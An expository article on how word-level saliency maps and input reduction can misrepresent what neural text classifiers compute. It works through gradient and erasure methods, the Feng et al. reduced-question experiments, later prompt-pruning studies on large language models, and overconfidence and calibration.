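# When saliency maps and input reduction mislead about neural text classifiers

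## What does a word-level saliency map claim to show?

A saliency map scores each word of an input text by its importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Software usually highlights the words in color, with deeper color for larger scores. The term "attribution" refers to both the score and any method that produces it. Researchers in computer vision had already highlighted the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output, and *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to the words of a sentence.

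Developers want saliency maps mostly for debugging. A text classifier can do well on a standard test set for a bad reason. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains an explicit rating such as "7 / 10". A developer who saw the rating highlighted but not the prose would know what to fix. But several different formulas are called "importance", and they can give the same word very different scores, sometimes with opposite signs.

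### From a text to a confidence

A neural text classifier begins with a tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens. These are words or pieces of words: the tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model, cuts "midlife" into "mid" and "life". (Researchers usually speak of words even when they score tokens.) A lookup table then maps each token to an embedding, a vector of real numbers that the model learned in training. The network combines the embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and outputs one real number for each label, called a logit. Finally the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

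p(j | x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the label it predicts. If the logits for two labels are 2 and 0, the softmax returns 0.88 and 0.12, so the model predicts the first label with a confidence of 0.88.

Most of the experiments that cast doubt on saliency maps for text date from 2018 to 2022. The classifiers typically used either an LSTM, which processes words one at a time and maintains a running state, or BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text that processes all the words together.

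The same few tasks recur in this research. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text as positive or negative. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains passages from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average, while IMDB contains whole reviews about ten times as long. In textual entailment, usually studied with the SNLI dataset, the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In reading comprehension, studied with the SQuAD dataset, the model is given a paragraph and a question and picks out the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question. This is also classification, since the model chooses a start position and an end position, with a confidence score for each.

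### Taking a word out

The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to delete the word and run the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did so and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, state the method in terms of confidence. Write y for the label the model predicts on the full text x, f(y | x) for its confidence in that label, and x₋ᵢ for the text without word i. Then

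leave-one-out(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

A word scores high if deleting it sharply lowers the model's confidence. A score is negative if deleting the word raises confidence, and the erasure experiments of 2016 found many such words. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, deleting "bonehead" moved an LSTM toward the correct label. The advantage of leave-one-out is that each score measures the model's actual response to a real text, though one with a word missing. The drawback is that a text of n words requires n additional runs of the model.

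### Gradients as a shortcut

The gradient of the output f (which can be the confidence or the logit) with respect to the embedding xᵢ, written ∇ᵢf, is a vector with one partial derivative for each dimension of the embedding. It gives the rate at which f changes when the embedding moves a very small distance. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradients for all words.

A first-order Taylor expansion connects this quantity to leave-one-out. For a small shift δ in the embedding of word i,

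f(x with xᵢ + δ in place of xᵢ) ≈ f(x) + ∇ᵢf · δ

Now suppose that removing the word amounts to moving its embedding to the zero vector, so that δ = −xᵢ. Rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

The left side is a form of leave-one-out. The right side, the dot product of gradient and embedding, is the attribution method known as gradient × input. The derivation makes two simplifications. First, it represents deleting a word by replacing its embedding with a zero vector, although deletion also moves every later word up one place. Second, it applies an expansion that holds for small shifts to the whole distance from xᵢ to zero, over which f may curve considerably. Neither simplification made much difference in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, who report that the approximation picked the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

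Any method based on the gradient has to turn a vector into a single score per word, because, as *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, the raw calculation yields one number for each embedding dimension and users want one for each word. There are two common ways to do it:

- The L2 norm, ‖∇ᵢf‖₂, is the length of the gradient vector. It measures the fastest change in f that a tiny movement of the embedding could cause in any direction whatever, and it is never negative.
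- The signed dot product, ∇ᵢf · xᵢ, takes account only of the direction in which the word's own embedding points, and it can be positive or negative.

A word's gradient can be very long and still have a dot product of zero with the word's embedding, if the two vectors are at right angles. Some papers combine the methods. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) takes the absolute value of the dot product and divides it by the total over all words, which makes the scores easy to compare but discards the sign.

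The choice of method can reverse a word's ranking, as it did for one SST-2 sentence that Bastings and colleagues ran through a BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" received the highest score in the sentence under the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest under gradient × input. It also came last under LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with random words masked. Under integrated gradients, described below, it ranked in the middle. A developer checking whether the classifier had attached a sentiment to actors' names could have found support for either answer.

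*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to show how a gradient differs from a gradient multiplied by its input. Final capital is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would earn more in the second investment. Multiplying each gradient by the sum invested gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global.

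### Averaging the gradient

Two refinements replace the gradient at a single point with an average over several. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the observation that image maps based on raw gradients look noisy. They suspected that the derivative of the output fluctuates sharply over distances too small to matter, and showed such fluctuations for one pixel along a path on which the picture looked the same to a person throughout. Their remedy is to add random Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to the input n times over and average the resulting gradients:

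SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ε)

For images they found that more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. For text, the noise goes into the embeddings.

Integrated gradients addresses a different fault, saturation. A function can climb steeply and then level off, and at a point on the level stretch its gradient is zero however much the input did to get it there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function rises from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient × input. Their method starts from a baseline input x′ meant to represent the absence of any signal, follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the difference between the two ends:

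IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the average gradient from 0 to 2 is one half and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full rise of the function. This illustrates a general property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 points and checking that the attributions add up.

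For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the all-zero embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients, but acknowledges that it isn't a valid input. Others use the embedding of a mask, padding or unknown-word token, so "integrated gradients" can refer to methods with different baselines. The method has strong mathematical support, since several sets of axioms single it out. But each of those proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, and axioms cannot determine which baseline a sentence should have.

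All of this also applies to large language models, because predicting the next token is classification with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient attribution to the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 model families. One of its three scores is the L2 norm of the gradient of a chosen token's logit, which is the plain gradient method under a new name. In a LLaMA-3.2 example, this score traces the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" earlier in the prompt. For the other two scores, f is a property of the whole predicted distribution or of the model's certainty. The paper compares its scores with older methods, including gradient × input.

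### Where the methods agree

There is one kind of classifier for which the choice among leave-one-out, gradient × input and integrated gradients makes no difference. Take a linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and adds up a contribution from each word:

z = b + w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ

Here w is a vector of learned weights and b a constant. Deleting word i lowers the logit z by exactly w·xᵢ. The gradient with respect to xᵢ is w, so gradient × input is again w·xᵢ. Along the path from a zero baseline the gradient never changes, its average is still w, and integrated gradients also returns w·xᵢ. The scores plus b sum to the logit, and nothing about the prediction is left over for a map to leave out. (The plain gradient is the odd one out. It equals w for every word, so its L2 norm would color the whole text evenly.)

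Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on IMDB reviews and found that the saliency methods they compared gave equivalent results. They took this as a sign that each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its neighbors. When they used an LSTM on the same reviews, the methods gave different results.

### Two words that interact

Independence is what fails in ordinary language. Consider the smallest model that handles negation:

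z = 2·good − 4·(not·good)

Each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and z is the logit for "positive". The word "good" alone gives z = 2, "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the model correctly labels the phrase negative.

Removing "good" changes the logit from −2 to 0, so leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −2 − 0 = −2. Removing "not" changes the logit from −2 to 2, so "not" scores −4. Gradient × input gives the same scores, because both inputs equal 1 and the derivatives are 2 − 4·not = −2 with respect to "good" and −4·good = −4 with respect to "not". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. At a fraction α of the way, the derivatives are 2 − 4α for "good" and −4α for "not". Averaging them over the path gives scores of 0 for "good" and −2 for "not".

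| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Gradient × input | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The first two rows each sum to −6, although z is −2. Deleting either word removes the product term, worth −4, so both words are assigned all of it. Integrated gradients divides the term equally, giving "good" its own 2 plus half of −4, for a total of 0, and "not" the other half, −2. These scores sum to z, but the 0 doesn't mean that "good" is irrelevant, since deleting it moves the logit from −2 to 0. The scores also depend on the baseline. Starting from the text "good" rather than from empty text, integrated gradients assigns −4 to "not" and 0 to "good".

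All of these numbers are correct. The −2 for "good" is the effect of deleting it from this phrase, and the 0 is its share of the change in output between an empty text and the full one, along one path. The effect of "good" by itself is +2, which appears in none of the rows. The formulas measure different things about the same function, and a colored word on a screen doesn't show which formula produced the color.

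A different formula for the scores wouldn't solve the problem either. As measured in the table, removing "good" changes the logit by −2, removing "not" changes it by −4, and removing both changes it by −2. Scores of −2 and −4 would match the individual removals, but they sum to −6, not −2. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, the sum of the scores matches the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs if and only if the model behaves linearly. They observe that one number per word gives too few degrees of freedom to capture interactions.

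The same thing happens in real networks, though less neatly. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", which it correctly classed as very negative. Its saliency map, made from absolute gradient values, highlighted "the plot is interesting" and barely highlighted "I hate the movie". Yet the network confidently labeled the second clause positive when the researchers ran it alone, so the first clause must have decided the negative label. They attributed the mismatch to the map's use of the first-order derivative, which only roughly approximates a word's contribution in a highly nonlinear model.

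### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map that had highlighted "hate" would have looked better, but it would not necessarily have been right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending and an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its result.

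Showing people maps and asking which ones seem sensible measures only plausibility. Even if the maps help people do their task better, that proves little about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though every map misdescribed the model's computation.

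Jacovi and Goldberg find that using heat maps as explanations relies on what they call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and even "not good" violates it, because the effect of "good" depends on "not". Feng and colleagues similarly object that a heat map suggests a weighted sum of words even where the model computes nothing of the kind. Still, demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out every explanation simpler than the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and argue for degrees of faithfulness, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others.

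A map's faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare the map with. Researchers therefore treat the map as a claim about which words matter and test it by deleting words. They remove the highlighted words and expect the prediction to change (measured by comprehensiveness), or remove the others and expect it to stay the same (measured by sufficiency). These tests also rest on assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

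## What is left when the words marked unimportant are removed?

A saliency map also implies that deleting the words it leaves uncolored should make little difference. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a procedure they called input reduction. They deleted the lowest-scoring word of an input, scored the remaining words again, and repeated this for as long as the model kept its prediction. If low-scoring words are unimportant, the few words left at the end should justify the prediction, but the researchers often ended up with a fragment like "did".

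### The procedure

In its basic form, input reduction takes a trained classifier and one text:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the label y that it predicts.
2. Score every remaining word by gradient × input, taking f as the model's confidence in y.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on what remains.
4. If the model still predicts y, return to step 2. If it predicts anything else, put the last word back and stop.

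The text left at the end is the reduced input.

Input reduction ranks words by signed score, so it removes words with negative scores, whose deletion should raise confidence, before words with scores near zero. Confidence therefore tends to rise during reduction, which makes it less surprising that a model can be more confident on a fragment than on the full text.

The stopping rule depends only on the predicted label. The model's confidence can fall a long way without ending the process, as long as no other label overtakes the original prediction. With three labels, a confidence just above one third can be enough. For SQuAD, Feng and colleagues required the model to select exactly the same stretch of the paragraph as it did from the full input. They never used the correct answer, so the model's accuracy is the same on the reduced inputs as on the full ones by construction and is not an experimental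 finding.

Deleting only the lowest-scoring word at each step can miss a shorter fragment that a different early deletion would have led to. To find the shortest fragments possible, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions of the text and considers deleting any of the k lowest-scoring words. Each deletion still had to leave the prediction unchanged. They set k to max(1, min(5, L − 3)), where L is the current length of the text. A text of eight or more words thus has five candidate deletions at each step, a text of six has three, and a text of four or fewer has one. Beams wider than five took more computation and gave comparable results.

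They ran the search on three tasks, each with a two-part input, and shortened only one part. In SQuAD, they shortened the question and kept the whole paragraph. In SNLI, they shortened the hypothesis and kept the whole premise. In visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about an image, they shortened the question and kept the image. All three models used LSTMs to process text.

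### Two questions about a paragraph

One SQuAD paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

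Input reduction also shortened "What did Tesla establish following his Colorado experiments?" to "experiments ?", and "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "Who the defeat the".

Feng and colleagues printed every reduction step for one question. In the accompanying paragraph, two American football teams practiced before the Super Bowl, the Panthers at the San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model's answer was "Stanford University" at every step. The model's two confidence values are for the start and the end of the answer.

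| Question at this step | Start | End | Next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
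| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

Deleting "Broncos", the first word removed, makes it impossible to tell which team the question is about, and the paragraph offers an answer for each. Yet the model's confidence rose by 0.02 for the start of the answer and fell by 0.01 for the end. By the leave-one-out measure, the team's name had almost no importance, so a map that left it uncolored would have been accurate. Feng and colleagues accordingly blame the model here, not the attribution method. A developer who noticed the uncolored "Broncos" would have had good reason to distrust the model. But in other cases the model's fault appears only after several harmless-looking deletions, and a leave-one-out map of the full question does not reveal it.

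Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout the reduction, but in the last row, deleting "Where" roughly halved both values. The answer stayed the same because no other span of the paragraph scored higher, which is all the stopping rule requires. A stricter rule would have stopped one step earlier, at "Where did practice Super?", which is not much better as a question.

### How short the fragments were

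Reduction left an average of 2.27 words of each SQuAD question, 1.50 of each SNLI hypothesis and 2.30 of each VQA question. The search was designed to find extremely short inputs that kept the model's prediction, so these averages don't show how well predictions would survive the removal of arbitrary words. Confidence was slightly lower on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

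Individual cases could differ considerably from the overall pattern. One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis reads "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted a contradiction with 0.977 confidence. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, but its confidence fell to 0.706. A person would more likely say that the premise entails "dancing".

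A different model usually made the same predictions from the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues gave fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes to a second model with a different architecture, and its prediction matched the original model's for 81.3 percent of them.

All of these figures come from tasks in which half of the input stayed intact. When the question was reduced to "did", the model still had the entire paragraph about Tesla, and "Colorado Springs experiments" may be a likely answer to many questions about it. Feng and colleagues chose tasks with short questions because they make the problem obvious, since a person needs more than one word to know what the question is. They also tried input reduction on sentiment analysis and on Quizbowl, a trivia task, where the text is the whole input, and report "similar results" but give no numbers. The missing numbers matter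 especially for sentiment analysis, because a film review reduced to "excellent" would be a sensible explanation.

### What people made of the fragments

To test whether the fragments were meaningless, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task on the original inputs and another on the reduced ones. In a second experiment, workers saw an original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and said which they preferred. A figure of 50 in the last column means they had no preference.

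| Task | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred over random cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

(The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.)

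Workers' accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and SNLI entailment examples, while the model would get all the same reduced inputs right because of how the sample was chosen. The evidence that reduced inputs support no label is weaker for the other two SNLI classes. Accuracy on neutral examples hardly fell, from 55.40 to 52.66 percent, probably because "neutral" is the natural answer when a hypothesis says too little to settle anything. Workers who saw a meaningless fragment would therefore often be right by default. The same habit would explain why accuracy on entailment dropped below the one third expected from blind guessing. It is harder to explain in this way why workers still recognized 60.60 percent of contradictions, which suggests that many of the fragments kept some usable evidence. For instance, the word "sleeping" alone would contradict a premise about people running. The claim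 that reduced inputs support no label at all is therefore too strong for SNLI.

Feng and colleagues describe workers' preferences between the outputs of input reduction and randomly cut inputs as "almost fifty-fifty". That is true for SQuAD and two of the SNLI classes. For VQA, workers preferred the output of input reduction 61.60 percent of the time, which would rarely happen in a sample of 200 if they had no preference. For the entailment class of SNLI, they leaned toward the randomly cut inputs.

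Feng and colleagues concluded that the reduced inputs were not explanations. They compared these inputs to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. They attributed the reduced inputs to the model's overconfidence, which they tried to lower by retraining.

### The same kind of deletion as an explanation

Another group arrived at a similar procedure in the same year and drew a more hopeful conclusion. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of words S that is enough, with every other word masked, to keep the model's output at or above a chosen threshold τ:

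f(x_S) ≥ τ

They present such a subset as a rationale for the decision and describe the method as entirely faithful to the model. It is faithful in one sense, because the model does reach the threshold on those words alone.

Unlike input reduction, their search masks a word by replacing it with an average embedding, so the text keeps its length and the other words keep their positions. It also continues past the first failure, masking words one at a time until none remain and each time choosing the word whose loss lowers the output least. It masks every word because the output can fall below the threshold τ and recover after further masking. It then restores the words in reverse order until the output reaches τ. To find more evidence, the search masks all the restored words and starts again on the rest of the text, until what remains can no longer reach τ.

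Meeting the threshold is also harder than keeping the label unchanged. If τ were 0.85, a value Carter and colleagues used for beer reviews, "Where did practice Super?" would still pass, but "did practice Super?" would fail.

The results on beer reviews were readable. Carter and colleagues trained networks to predict the ratings that reviewers gave to a beer's aroma, appearance and palate. "Smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple" were among the subsets of words that most often sufficed for a positive aroma prediction. The task probably explains much of the contrast with "did", because a few words can express an opinion about a smell, whereas a question about a paragraph depends on how its words fit together.

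The model and human readers often relied on different parts of a review. In some reviews, annotators had marked the sentences that expressed an opinion about the aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave the LSTM only those sentences, its output often fell well below its output for the full review.

They also tested attribution rankings. For each review, they kept as many top-ranked words from integrated gradients or LIME as their own subset contained, and masked the rest. The classifier's output often fell far short of the threshold, and reaching it required many more words from these rankings. So the highest-scoring words on a map of the full text are not necessarily enough to produce the prediction. Masking the other words can change a word's effect on the output, as in the "not good" example.

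The same four researchers later found that image classifiers also accept inputs that look like nonsense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used backward selection to keep only 5 percent of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One of their networks classified 94.76 percent of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.17 percent of the full images. Four people who tried the same task on 100 of the reduced images averaged 19.2 percent, where guessing would give 10.

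Carter and colleagues then tested whether the surviving pixels were a quirk of one network. They trained new networks only on the 5 percent of pixels that remained in each image, and these networks reached about 95 percent accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Networks trained on a random 5 percent of pixels reached only about 51 percent. Carter and colleagues concluded that the remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns in the dataset, which a network can use even though a person cannot see them. They note that Feng and colleagues did not examine this possibility for text. The argument is incomplete, though, because the pixels were selected using the original network's own prediction as the target, so the selection itself may reveal the label.

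If the patterns are real, a faithful explanation will sometimes look absurd. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should output the nonsensical subset, and that a method that favors sensible-looking features may mislead its users into trusting the model. On this view, "did" is an accurate explanation of a model that needs almost nothing from the question.

That defense is limited, because a subset that is sufficient for a prediction is not necessarily the one the model used. A single beer review contained three separate subsets, each sufficient for the same positive prediction. On the images, two versions of the search selected different pixels. The model gives the same answer to "did" as to the full question about Astor's money, but it may still have used "spend" and "money" when they were there.

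A subset of the input that is sufficient for one model is often not sufficient for another. For beer reviews, subsets from the LSTM usually failed to reach the threshold in a second network, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, other networks classified one network's subsets with only 26 to 29 percent accuracy. By contrast, agreement on reduced SNLI inputs was 81.3 percent. The tests may explain part of the difference, since agreeing on one of three labels is easier than reaching a high threshold or choosing the right class out of ten.

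### BERT classifiers

Input reduction soon became an ordinary debugging tool. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a software toolkit for explaining the predictions of language-processing models, includes it alongside saliency maps. In its demonstration, a model that tags names in a sentence needed only the word "named" to tag a person, "at" to tag an organization and "in downtown" to tag a location. These remaining words make sense because English speakers use such words to introduce names.

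In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) applied input reduction to BERT classifiers that judged the sentiment toward one named thing in a restaurant or laptop review, such as the staff or the fans. They scored words by leave-one-out and never deleted the name of the thing. For "The staff should be a bit more friendly", a standard BERT model wrongly predicted positive, and its reduced input kept "friendly". Two versions with extra pretraining on reviews correctly predicted negative, and their reduced inputs kept "should". The fragments suggest that these two models used "should" and the standard one did not, which is the kind of help developers hope for from input reduction.

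Not every leftover was so clear. One sentence mentions a friend who "had a burger" before praising some pancakes. The model with extra pretraining on laptop reviews correctly judged the sentiment toward the burger as neutral, and input reduction kept only the word "had". Rietzler and colleagues suggest that "had" is typical of factual statements in laptop reviews, such as a processor's speed. They may be right, but they did not test this, and readers who look for meaning in a fragment can usually find some. They also selected their examples to explain errors, gave no average length and ran no test with outside readers, so their cases don't show how often BERT keeps its prediction on nonsense.

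### Prompts to large language models

With a large language model, "the same prediction" can mean an identical sentence instead of one label. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues used this stricter condition in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They had Pythia-6.9B (an open model with 6.9 billion parameters) continue passages from Wikipedia, then deleted tokens from each passage one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. When several deletions qualified, they picked one at random. More than 99.5 percent of the prompts could lose at least one token. On average, they removed 23.8 of about 39 tokens, or 61 percent, and the averages were similar for five other models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

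About 15 tokens remained after pruning, far more than the one or two words left in the 2018 work. This is expected, since the model has to reproduce a continuation of about eight tokens. Pruning almost never removed the prompt's last token. Some prompts lost only modifiers and stayed grammatical, but Rakotonirina and colleagues describe many others as seemingly unstructured lists of tokens, or telegraphic text at best.

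Larger cuts can still leave text that makes sense. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened the worked examples in a prompt that teaches a model to turn requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software-testing method that deletes large chunks first and then smaller ones. They counted a deletion as harmless only if the model produced the same formulas for two test requests, and did so again on a repeat run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed an average of 65.3 percent of the characters, ranging from 38.4 percent for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to 87.3 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the ordinary prose disappeared, but the identifiers and formulas tended to stay, so a person could still see the pattern of the task. The study tested only one prompt,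 which was 1,749 characters long.

In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) pruned the worked examples in prompts until they read as "gibberish". The models did as well as before or better on a range of tasks, including classification on SNLI. In a pilot experiment on arithmetic problems, the instruction "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" scored 86.7 percent, while the grammatical sentence it was cut from scored 81.5 percent. But they left the text to be classified intact, and they kept the cuts that raised accuracy, whether or not individual predictions changed. They also tried attribution methods for choosing which tokens to prune, and found none that worked reliably. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) had more success, though it removed much less text. It scores the tokens of a prompt with a small BERT model and drops the lowest-scoring ones. On four tasks, most of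 the large models kept their performance when 20 percent of the prompt was removed.

None of these experiments repeats the 2018 test on a large language model. To repeat it, researchers would take a text that the model classifies, search for the smallest part that the model still gives the same label, and ask people to label that part.

Cutting words from the question by a fixed rule gives a very different result. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from which a program had removed whole classes of words. Removing articles, prepositions and similar words lowered accuracy. When only nouns and numbers remained, accuracy collapsed, in some cases to single digits. The program chose words by part of speech, without checking the model's predictions. Input reduction checks the prediction after every deletion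 and keeps only the cuts that leave it unchanged, so it can find the rare fragments that preserve an answer even when most cuts of the same size would change it.

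## Why do models stay confident on meaningless fragments?

A softmax classifier always gives some label the highest probability, because its probabilities sum to one whether the text is a full question or the word "did". But this doesn't explain why that label so often matches the prediction for the full text, or why its probability is so high. Feng and colleagues mainly blame training, which leaves neural networks with poor estimates of uncertainty. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the datasets, where a word that means little to a person may still be good statistical evidence for a label. Both explanations could be right, since a clue in the data could determine the label while poor uncertainty estimates inflate the confidence.

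### Confidence far from the training data

Maximum-likelihood training, the usual method for classifiers, adjusts a model's weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. With two labels, let d be the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other. The training loss on one example is

−log f(y | x) = log(1 + exp(−d))

At a logit gap of d = 2, the model classifies the example correctly with a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. Raising d to 4 would cut the loss to 0.018 and raise the confidence to 0.98, so training keeps widening the gap after the model has the right answer. Training doesn't narrow the gap on fragments, because crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses as ordinary descriptions and the loss hardly depends on the model's output for a hypothesis like "dancing". The model's confidence on such a fragment is a by-product of weights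 that fit other inputs.

Feng and colleagues compare reduced inputs to the "rubbish class examples" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which are degenerate inputs that a person would not put in any of the available classes. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to networks that classify handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A network with piecewise linear units made errors on 98.35 percent of the samples, and its confidence on those errors averaged 92.8 percent. A model with no hidden layers made errors on 59.8 percent, so depth was not the cause.

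One explanation for this confidence is linearity. If the logits are linear functions of the input, the gaps between them grow in proportion to the distance traveled in a given direction, and confidence grows too. A network of radial basis functions, which respond only near particular points, made no errors on the noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) extended the argument to ReLU networks, a very common family that divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line leading outward eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits almost always grow without limit.

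This argument fits text less well than images. Deleting words doesn't move an input outward, because the remaining words keep the same embeddings from a fixed table. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that inputs with a bounded range can't produce arbitrarily high confidence. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that a question without "Broncos" is very close to a valid question, whereas noise is far from any real image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same linear explanation for adversarial examples, and it is disputed there too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an adversarial image and its original usually lie in different linear regions, with many more regions between them than in a random direction. For text, then, the argument supports only the claim that training leaves confidence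 on fragments unconstrained, not that the confidence must be high.

### Why rescaling the confidence doesn't help

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured the mismatch by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. For an LSTM-based classifier on SST-2, the average gap was 6.63 percentage points.

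Their preferred correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive constant T before the softmax:

confidence = maxⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues chose T on held-out examples, and the gap between the sentiment classifier's confidence and its accuracy fell to 1.84 percentage points.

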